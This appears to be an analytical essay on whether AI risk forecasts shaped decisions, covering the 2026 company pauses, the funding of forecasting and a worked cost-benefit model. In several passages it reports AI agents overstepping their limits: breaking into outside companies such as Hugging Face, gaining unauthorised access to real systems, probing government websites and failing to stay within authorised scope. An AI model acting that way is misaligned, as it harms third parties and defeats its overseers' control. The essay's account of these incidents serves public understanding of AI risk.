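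Researchers can't test such a law by waiting for epidemics either, because they would be too rare. At a risk of 0.3 per cent a year, there would be about one every 330 years, and at 1.25 per cent, one every 80 years. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, forecasters who said 0.2 per cent and forecasters who said 1.5 per cent will look equally good. Any numerical estimate of the law's effect therefore has to come from judgment, and no one can check it soon enough to be useful.

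Forecasters can show their reasoning so that others can test each part of it. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti set out to convert the results of capability tests into estimates of risk, and FRI helped him run a forecasting survey for it. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's head, thinks forecasts are most useful alongside detailed reports of this kind, ideally several by people who disagree. Few such reports exist so far. Righetti also co-wrote FRI's panel study and the laboratory trial, so the three projects are not independent of one another.

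### Did the forecasts change company policy?

Rosenberg says FRI's work has informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company must have as its models become more capable. This would be a clear case of forecasting helping to set priorities, since the companies already accept that biological misuse is a danger and have to decide how to prevent it. But Rosenberg does not name any company, safeguard or policy change. He says most of the details are confidential and that FRI shares its case studies mainly with its funders.

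Companies have good reasons to keep security planning private, so the lack of public detail is only weak evidence against him. But it means outsiders have to rely on what FRI says, and FRI raises money by pointing to its influence. The funders know more, but FRI chose the examples they see.

One critic who replied to Rosenberg thought the scaling policies were either not very good or ignored by companies in favour of profits. The critic thought the companies would probably have behaved the same without FRI, but also suspected FRI had made the policies worse. Superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament gave human extinction from AI a very low probability, and a company that trusted them might settle for weaker safeguards.

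Rosenberg answered that superforecasters and specialists mostly agree about biological and cyber risks, which are the risks FRI has worked on with companies. The 2025 panel supports him on biological risk, but both groups can be wrong, as they were about the virology test. The direction of any influence also depends on which figures a company read, because a fivefold rise in risk supports stronger safeguards, while the small fall after the trial supports relaxing them slightly.

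Some companies had built biosecurity safeguards before FRI published its forecast in July 2025. The trial had started on 26 June, and Active Site had to arrange for models without their usual safeguards. FRI may, however, have shown the companies its results before publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, also helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. This shows that the companies wanted evidence about biological risk, but not that a forecast changed what they did.

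On 4 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking American legislators to make screening of DNA orders mandatory, one of the measures that the panel had judged. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, described the letter as a request for safeguards against a threat that the companies' own technology had helped create. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, published the text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

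The letter cites no risk forecast. It mentions that AI systems now outperform virologists on technical questions, calls the evidence about present danger "genuinely mixed", and says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". DNA companies founded a consortium to develop voluntary safeguards in 2009, well before chatbots became a concern. The signatories include Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has warned that AI could let ordinary people kill millions.

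When people with such different expectations choose the same measure, a better forecast of AI progress adds little to the decision whether to adopt it. An estimate of how much screening would help might still persuade a legislator worried about the cost. The panel's other proposal, which the letter doesn't make, is to keep the leading models closed. This is a much harder choice because it would take useful tools away from researchers and companies that rely on downloadable models. A government considering it would need to know how much risk closed models would remove once screening is in place, and a conditional forecast of that could change the decision.

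## What led companies and governments to slow down in 2026

The company heads who asked for DNA screening in June could support it whatever they expected of AI, and most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers. AI companies bear the burden of slowing down AI development themselves, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did so for short periods in 2026. Forecasts of dangerous AI had been public for years, while the break-ins by AI agents at outside companies became known only in July, so we can use the events of 2026 to compare how forecasts and incidents influenced decisions to act.

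| When in 2026 | What happened | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Unclear tests, politics, limits of acting alone |
| April | Anthropic moves staff to security and freezes changes to its training tasks | Trends in its own use of AI, and faults it had found |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a coordinated way to pause | Forecast |
| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training | Incident |
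| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Forecast |
| July–August | Anthropic pauses security tests and some training | Incidents |
| September | Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Faster progress, an incident and a forecast |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again | Incidents |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a safety accord | Public trust |
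| November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait before new models do capabilities research | Forecast |

### A forecast that loosened a promise

Anthropic had an official forecast of AI capabilities long before it slowed anything down. In March 2025 it told the US government to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* identified no other AI company with an official timeline. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI could damage civilisation unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

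A month later, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a given danger level, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive also told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

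Anthropic wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It had not come to think that dangerous AI was further away, and a company that expected to reach those levels in 2040 could have waited. A promise to pause restricts a company little while the trigger is distant, so expecting early arrival probably made Anthropic less willing to bind itself, which is the opposite of what the persuasion claim implies.

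Measurements had also persuaded fewer people than Anthropic hoped. It had expected evidence that a model had crossed a danger level to help convince governments and rivals. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

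Anthropic slowed some of its work in April, months before it knew of any break-in. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's security team had "seen where agentic AI use was heading" and concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. For about a month, Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models practise and earn rewards, and during that time it found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

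A rough projection from what staff could see inside the company was enough to change which safety work Anthropic prioritised. But that work overlooked the environments in which outside partners tested Anthropic's models, and the July disclosures later revealed failures there. Anthropic also wrote this account after those disclosures, when it had good reason to show that it had acted early.

### The incidents and the pauses

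On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its AI agents had broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave details of a two-week pause in August. Axios describes Altman as a leading supporter of faster AI development, so the incident may have persuaded him after years of forecasts had failed to.

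OpenAI's accident also led Anthropic to review its own test transcripts, something Anthropic's early forecast had not done. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's congressional office, the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April.

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It restarted most of this work once it had better monitoring. The pauses covered the kinds of work that had gone wrong or might go wrong in the same way, and they lasted about as long as the repairs took. Neither their scope nor their length depended on a forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive.

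OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, from the Associated Press, links the pause to agents that probed US government websites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India points to another incident on 20 September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

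### The letter from inside the companies

A week after OpenAI's first disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

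The letter, which the blogger thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, gives as its reason a forecast that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. It mentions no incident. Nate Soares of MIRI suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" was chosen so that readers would think of the recent break-ins while signatories thought of AI that could replace humanity.

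*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the signatory list with 70 public comments. Only one, from a data engineer at Meta, mentions the Hugging Face break-in, and none mentions *AI 2027* or METR's time horizons. Many signatories wrote about competition between companies, and some wrote about what they had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first phase of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. His colleague Max Kaufmann said that things were going much faster than he had expected a year earlier.

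The silence about the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence that it didn't matter. OpenAI's employees had reason not to dwell on their employer's failure, and the organisers may have written the letter before 21 July. The signature rates are more informative. Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. If the incident had been the main reason people signed, OpenAI's staff should have been the most likely to sign, since it happened at their company. Yet Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, two days before Anthropic disclosed any incidents of its own. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, so the difference may reflect whom it hires more than what they learned from its forecasts.

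After years of following AI, thezvi still wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but thought it was too early to force one. The incident changed that view, and thezvi then thought OpenAI might have to halt work to fix severe problems with its models' behaviour.

The letter's forecast doesn't have to be very accurate to justify its request. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much such automation would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. It still favours some preparation. Tools for slowing down take years to negotiate and cost little compared with a slowdown, so they can be worth building even if the chance of needing them is modest.

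### Amodei's two reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he acknowledged had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

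In this argument, the break-in is evidence of how such agents behave, and the forecast is about how much harm they could do when they are more capable. Without the forecast, a company could treat the break-in as a security fault and fix it. The break-in gave Amodei new evidence for the warning he had already made in January.

He also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, even a perfect forecast in 2023 would not have justified slowing down immediately, although it could have helped people prepare to use the extra time later.

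More than 20 researchers made a similar case that month in a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that some of the paper's tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark had already signed the July letter, and the paper came too late to cause the summer's pauses. It may have made the forecast more credible to people outside the companies, but no one has publicly traced a later decision to it.

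### Counting the research that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic also published its R&D Automation Index, which bears on Amodei's first reason. The index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

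The index describes work that has already happened, but people care about it mainly because they want to know when AI will be able to build its successors without help. Estimating that requires extrapolation, and two values can support very different forecasts. If the share rises by another 25 percentage points in six months, it will be 51 per cent in February 2027. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work instead grow by the same factor again (about 35), the share will be 92 per cent.

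The share also doesn't show how fast research is going. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Suppose the index measured working time and Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, while everything else took as long as before. Research would then go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

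The ratings may also be unreliable, since a model might exaggerate Claude's role or misjudge which decisions mattered in a project. Outside researchers could check them by rating a random sample of the same projects. Anthropic has few good alternatives to these ratings because its best tests of AI on set research tasks have saturated, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

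An index like this could still trigger action without anyone agreeing on a date. A proposal published in Noahpinion would have governments specify how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to respond once they exceed that level. A forecast would help governments choose the level, much as it can for a compute threshold. But a company that rated its own work would have a reason to report a low number.

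### The accord and the refusals

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or testing method.

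The accord cites the trust of customers and the public as a reason to develop AI safely. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes text in which companies also promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording probably reflects the summer's incidents. The accord contains no date for superintelligence and no limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

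Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had already refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The US and Chinese governments both knew about the break-ins. They did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which helps after an accident but doesn't slow AI development.

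The lead lawmakers behind three AI safety laws that American states had already passed drew a different conclusion from the same events. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called the incidents a "warning shot" and asked companies to coordinate the pace of development. People seem to have interpreted the incidents according to their earlier beliefs and interests.

### Incidents, preparation or self-interest

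The companies paused soon after they learned of the break-ins, which best explain the timing. Anthropic's forecast had been public for 16 months by July 2026, and neither it nor similar forecasts are known to have stopped a major training run.

The incidents don't explain as well why people asked for international tools to control the pace of AI, since a company can fix its own test environments without a treaty. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) traces this call to the company's warning that AI could be designing and training its own successors within two years. The proposal therefore already existed when the incidents made more people willing to consider it. This fits the idea that forecasts prepare people, but it would also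 fit if the signatories were responding to seeing AI take over more of their own work.

Fudan University also offers a commercial explanation. Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion days before its June call. Warnings about a product's power can advertise it, and an industry-wide slowdown could protect the leading companies. But investors may dislike a company that says it should develop its product more slowly. Self-interest could explain either a warning or silence, so the timing of the filing proves little about Anthropic's motives.

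Legal pressure is easier to test as an explanation. Breaking into another company's computers exposes a developer to lawsuits and investigations, and Axios reports that the government had already become a gatekeeper for the industry after Anthropic revealed the abilities of Claude Mythos in April. A company worried mainly about liability should react more strongly to harm to outsiders than to problems that stay inside the company. OpenAI's summer pause fits either explanation, but Anthropic's account of its April freeze is evidence against liability as the full explanation, because the company delayed its own work over faults that had harmed no known outsider.

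The companies hold records that could distinguish these causes. Signing dates would show how many people signed the July letter before the 21st, and early drafts would show whether the organisers changed it after the break-in. Minutes of the decisions to pause might show whether executives discussed legal advice, forecasts or only repairs. It would also help to compare companies that had no incidents but whose leaders expected superhuman AI soon with companies that had incidents but whose leaders expected it later.

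Anthropic has since begun testing whether a forecast alone can restrain a company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. This wait resembles the month of safety research that a researcher proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum in January, though there is no evidence that Anthropic took the idea from there.

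In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thought the offer was absurdly small. If AI reaches a critical level after six more generations of Claude, waits of up to 14 days per generation would add up to at most 84 days. Anthropic also loses little by waiting while it is among the leaders. If a rival releases a much better model and Anthropic still waits the full 14 days, that will be better evidence that a forecast can make a company delay than anything its executives have written.

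## The dispute over funding forecasting, and how to divide resources

Anthropic can act on its own forecast by delaying its own research, but independent forecasters have no such research to delay, and most depend on donors. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes forecasting grants from other budgets. Marcus Abramovitch, the former top forecaster on Manifold, welcomed the closure and argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that effective altruists should end the remaining funding too.

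### The case for stopping, and the reply

Abramovitch estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years on forecasting. He thinks this is enough that any results should be visible by now. Donors to other causes can point to hens freed from cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and AI bills that passed or nearly passed. He knows of very few cases in which someone made a demonstrably better decision after getting a forecast.

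He accepts that the first grants may have been reasonable bets, but argues that a funder who makes many risky grants in the hope of a few huge successes has to stop when the successes don't come. He thinks the funding continued because forecasting had become part of effective altruist culture. In his account, clever people enjoy it as a game, and someone who corrects a market from 57 to 53 per cent can feel that they have improved the world's knowledge. He also objects that the money went to platforms and software. If forecasts were so useful, he argues, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions.

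Josh Rosenberg, who runs FRI, replied that he shares many of these concerns and that forecasting research has had far less impact than he hoped. But he thinks Abramovitch chose the wrong comparison. Our World in Data, which publishes global statistics online, can't count the lives it saves either, because its benefits are spread across many readers. Rosenberg also says that FRI is only a little over three years old, and that most serious attempts to fit forecasts to decision-makers' needs are about as new. With many billions of dollars going into AI policy, he considers it reasonable to spend a very small fraction on learning whose expectations to trust.

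One of his examples is the effect of AI on the economy. Governments will probably spend billions responding to it, and they listen mainly to economists. Some researchers at Epoch AI think economists are badly wrong about the next few years. FRI is recording what each group expects so that governments can later see who was right. This will help only if governments find out before they commit the money.

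Given Rosenberg's comparison with Our World in Data, forecasters needn't count the lives they save, but they should still name decisions that their work influenced. His strongest claims, about AI companies' safety policies and national security officials, concern private advice that outsiders can't check. Another commenter named a decision from farm animal welfare. Research for Open Philanthropy had found that growing meat from cells would be very difficult, and the commenter thought this had plausibly moved millions of dollars to better uses, such as cage-free campaigns. That would be a case of forecasting changing priorities, although another participant was less sure that the forecast was right.

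### Checking the figures

Abramovitch said he took his figures from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets. Public lists account for less than half of his $100 million. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, lists ten forecasting grants between August 2021 and February 2025, worth $28.2 million. A list from Open Philanthropy adds four grants to the forecasting platform Metaculus, worth $9.1 million. A commenter put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, but the Good Ventures list probably already includes $10.1 million of that. Counting that overlap once, the three sources add up to about $43 million.

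The true figure must be higher, because the lists are incomplete and other funders have paid for forecasting too. Including the roughly $25 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI before October 2026 would bring the total to $68 million, but Abramovitch does not mention Epoch AI among his examples. Some of his figures were too high. He wrote that FRI had received tens of millions of dollars, but its grants on the Good Ventures list total $16.4 million. He also wrote that the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for clients, had received millions, but a staff member told him that most of its income comes from those clients, and he promised to correct the post.

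The $15.9 million also overstates a year's spending. According to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), $10.08 million of grants awarded that February cover three years of work. If the fund's total includes them, spreading them evenly over those years reduces the 2025 figure to about $9.2 million. That is close to another commenter's guess that AI-focused funders spend perhaps $10 million a year on forecasting. The commenter thought even that figure required counting projects such as METR and *AI 2027*.

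| Coefficient Giving's spending | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (on track) |
| Technical AI safety team | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Forecasting Fund | – | $15.9 million | closed in March |
| Epoch AI | – | – | $22.7 million |

The totals in the first row come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the technical safety figures come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The Forecasting Fund's grants in 2025 equalled 4.5 per cent of the first row, or 2.6 per cent if FRI's money is spread over three years. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* implies that the main funders together gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. Its figures rely partly on best guesses and count some money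 twice.

None of these totals shows governance work separately. Jason Green-Lowe, who wants AI governance groups to do more advocacy, counted people instead. In 2025 he found the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States. He left out Epoch AI, which had 22 staff, or about one for every 12 people he counted.

Although the Forecasting Fund closed and money for forecasting methods has probably shrunk, money for measuring and modelling AI has grown. The fund had planned to give $8–10 million for AI tools that help people forecast and reason, but in February it told applicants to expect fewer grants, according to a notice on Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*. Coefficient Giving has since agreed to give Epoch AI $68 million over three years, or nearly $23 million a year, which is more than the whole Forecasting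 Fund granted in 2025.

### Did forecasts bring in the billion?

Coefficient Giving's decision to expand its AI giving is a good candidate for the kind Abramovitch says he can't find. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September that giving was on track to pass $1 billion, and the organisation had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gave shorter timelines as the first reason for urgency. The organisation also has a new team that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

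Berger had long been sceptical. He wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and pointed to Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizons. He also wrote that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters and experts had predicted. So FRI's record of forecasts that turned out wrong may have helped persuade him.

An increase from $351 million to $1 billion adds about $650 million. If forecasts caused even 2.5 per cent of that increase, they brought in more money for safety than the Forecasting Fund granted in 2025. But the head of grantmaking attributed their change of mind largely to progress in AI itself, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the models. They also wanted grantees to be ready for a wave of new donors. Neither Epoch AI nor METR appears on Good Ventures' list of forecasting grants, so the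 increase is better evidence for paying people to measure AI than for funding the platforms that Abramovitch criticises.

### Four things a grant can buy

A researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has funded forecasting, thought people in the dispute were mixing up four kinds of investment. Calibration grants pay for research on making forecasts more accurate. Diffusion grants help spread the use of forecasting, for instance through a new platform. Capacity grants put forecasters inside influential institutions, and public goods grants support organisations whose forecasts anyone can use.

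Of the $37.4 million in grants that the two public lists itemise, about $20 million went to platforms and software and $16.4 million to FRI, which mostly does research. Only one grant, $33,000 for a forecasting session at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, has a title that suggests taking forecasts to a particular institution. FRI's grants were also meant to make forecasts more relevant to policy, so the real share spent on helping institutions use forecasts is larger. Still, the lists are consistent with the complaint from the Swift Centre's staff member, who agreed with Abramovitch that forecasting had probably received too much money but said that funders had hardly paid for anyone to help decision-makers use it.

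The Founders Pledge researcher had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed regarded the forecasts as a by-product. They valued having to write useful questions, find out where colleagues disagreed and break an argument into steps. If they are right, an evaluation of the grant should check whether the think tank's advice changed, because scoring the forecasts would miss most of the benefit.

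The researcher was much less keen on paying for greater precision, because no important institution would respond differently to forecasts of 63 and 65 per cent. Greater precision may also cost little. Abramovitch would rather ask three smart people than run a market, and an economist who collects forecasts of experimental results replied that five people already provide much of the benefit of a crowd. In the economist's data, averaging forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60 per cent, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about 60 per cent, leaving 16 per cent of the original. The economist reasonably saw this as a success for forecasting research. It also means that a funder can often get a decent answer from a small panel.

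Abramovitch's argument that useful forecasts would attract buyers applies better to some of the four kinds than to others. The Swift Centre's clients pay it, so it passes his test. A government committee may have no budget for forecasts even if it would use them, and nobody has much reason to pay for a public dataset that everyone else will read for free. Betting platforms need donations least, since Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars from investors, mostly to serve people who bet on sport and other subjects unrelated to AI safety.

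### Displaced effort and badly aimed questions

An earlier critic, Emrik (2022), worried more about researchers' attention than about money in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* The Future Fund, a large donor at the time, had offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities of AI catastrophe and of AGI arriving by certain dates. Emrik feared that such a prize would draw people away from the work they believed was most important, which could be a serious loss in a young field where nobody knows which approach is right. Even perfect predictions about AGI would not necessarily make it safer.

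Emrik also expected the value of forecasting research to run out sooner than that of direct work. Forecasters mostly compare existing arguments, so they learn the most in their first hours on a question, while people looking for solutions may keep finding new ones. A researcher who spends a year on a safety technique also learns whether it is promising while making progress on it. Forecasting builds less skill at solving technical problems than direct work does.

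One reply was that the prize was aimed at the funder's own beliefs. Convincing the Future Fund that catastrophe was likely might have led it to give almost exclusively to AI, which could matter more than what a few contestants would otherwise have done. The next day Emrik thought the arguments less important and restated them conditionally, saying that forecasting is wasteful for someone whose estimates already favour direct work if they are unlikely to find evidence that would change this. Good's theorem implies the same about information that can't change a choice.

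Forecasters can also fail to change a decision because they ask the wrong questions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, gives examples from a Metaculus tournament on AI, such as how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030. A funder could do little with the answer. He suggests asking whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed, or how Open Philanthropy will later judge its own safety grants, though he admits that these might be worse tournament questions.

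Other problems with forecasting are harder to fix. One of Sempere's colleagues knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. A question about whether AI will permanently disempower humanity would be resolved too late to help anyone. If a forecast of danger leads people to take precautions, they may prevent the danger and make the forecast look wrong.

Short-term success can also teach forecasters bad habits. Suppose the chance of a pandemic is 2 per cent a year, and one forecaster says 2 per cent every year while another says zero. There is a two in three chance that 20 years pass without a pandemic, in which case the forecaster who ignored the risk will have the better score. A funder who picks people by their track records could therefore hire those who are worst at the questions that matter most. Sempere nevertheless concluded that forecasting does reasonably well compared with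 the other ways effective altruists have tried to foresee AI's development, such as books, think-tank reports and online debate.

### Why support work has to stay small

Green-Lowe gives a general reason for keeping support work small. Support workers make core workers more productive, so their value depends on how many core workers there are. If a thousand builders have a year to fill a large plot with houses, one of them should work full-time as a surveyor, because a better layout helps all the others, but if there are only two builders, neither should spend the year surveying.

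Each extra layer of support makes this worse. In Green-Lowe's account, legislators can change AI companies' incentives directly, advocates try to influence legislators, drafters write bills for the advocates, and commentators improve the drafts. He puts general predictions, which no particular policy depends on, at least four steps from the companies. EA Funds, which launched a fund for work on transformative AI in 2026, also treats forecasting as an area that supports technical safety and governance.

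The comparison with surveyors is imperfect, because a surveyor can work on only one site at a time, while everybody can read the same forecast. A forecast for 6,000 people costs no more to produce than one for 60. As the field grows, each good forecast therefore becomes more valuable, but forecasting should probably take a smaller share of the field's resources. Some forecasts are also fewer than four steps away from a decision, such as one that a funder commissions to choose between two grants.

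### An invented example

To see how much a forecast could be worth, imagine a funder with two possible programmes. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme S | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Programme L | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |

Without a forecast, the funder should choose S and expect 6. A perfect forecast would raise this to 9. Now suppose that the forecast is right with probability $a$ whichever world it is, and that the funder follows it. The average is

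$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[10a + 1(1-a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[8a + 2(1-a)\big] = 1.5 + 7.5a$$

At 70 per cent accuracy this is 6.75, which is 12.5 per cent more than choosing S. At 60 per cent it is 6, the same as choosing S, so a forecast with accuracy of 60 per cent or less offers no improvement.

The gain also depends on being able to move the whole budget. If half of it is tied up in S, perhaps because the staff have the wrong skills for L, a funder who gets a forecast of long timelines can redirect only the other half, and the gain falls to 6.25 per cent.

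The example also shows why a small difference in a probability seldom matters. S is the better programme whenever the chance of short timelines is above 40 per cent, so revising the estimate from 63 to 65 per cent doesn't affect the choice. Revising it from 41 to 39 per cent does, but at 39 per cent S is worth 5.12 and L 5.27, so a funder who wrongly chose S would lose little. Forecasting helps most when it moves a funder's estimate from well on one side of 40 per cent to well on the other.

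Persuasion needs a separate estimate. Suppose that publishing the forecast has a 70 per cent chance of raising the value of direct work by a fifth, through extra money or adoption. It also has a 30 per cent chance of lowering that value by 30 per cent, for example by speeding up a race. The average effect is

$$0.7 \times 20\% - 0.3 \times 30\% = 5\%$$

The average effect falls to zero if the chance of harm is 40 per cent instead of 30. The experiments and cases on persuasion are far from sufficient for a funder to determine which figure is right.

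### From a gain to a budget

Suppose that forecasting takes a share $x$ of the budget and raises the value of the remaining direct work by a proportion $g$. The field breaks even when

$$(1-x)(1+g) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

If prioritisation and persuasion act independently, their gains multiply, giving 1.125 × 1.05 = 1.18.

| Source of the gain | Gain in direct work | Most that forecasting can be worth |
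|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation | 12.5% | 11% of the budget |
| Prioritisation, with half the budget stuck | 6.25% | 6% |
| Persuasion | 5% | 5% |
| Prioritisation and persuasion | 18% | 15% |

The figures in the last column are the most a funder could spend on forecasting without losing overall. A funder who spends 11 per cent of the budget to get a 12.5 per cent gain ends up where they started, because the better choice of work only makes up for the work they could no longer fund. If the same forecast costs 2 per cent of the budget, the funder should spend only that and keep a net gain of 10 per cent. The Forecasting Fund's share was below most of these limits, but that doesn't show the spending was justified, because even a small grant is wasted if it changes no decision.

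The best amount depends on how quickly returns diminish. Emrik expected the first hours of forecasting to be the most useful, and one simple way to represent this is

$$g(x) = 12.5\% \times \frac{x}{x + 1\%}$$

so that the first 1 per cent of the budget produces half of the possible prioritisation gain and the next 1 per cent only a sixth.

| Share spent on forecasting | Gain in direct work | Net effect on the field |
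|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3% | +5.2% |
| 2% | 8.3% | +6.2% |
| 3% | 9.4% | +6.1% |
| 5% | 10.4% | +4.9% |
| 10% | 11.4% | +0.2% |

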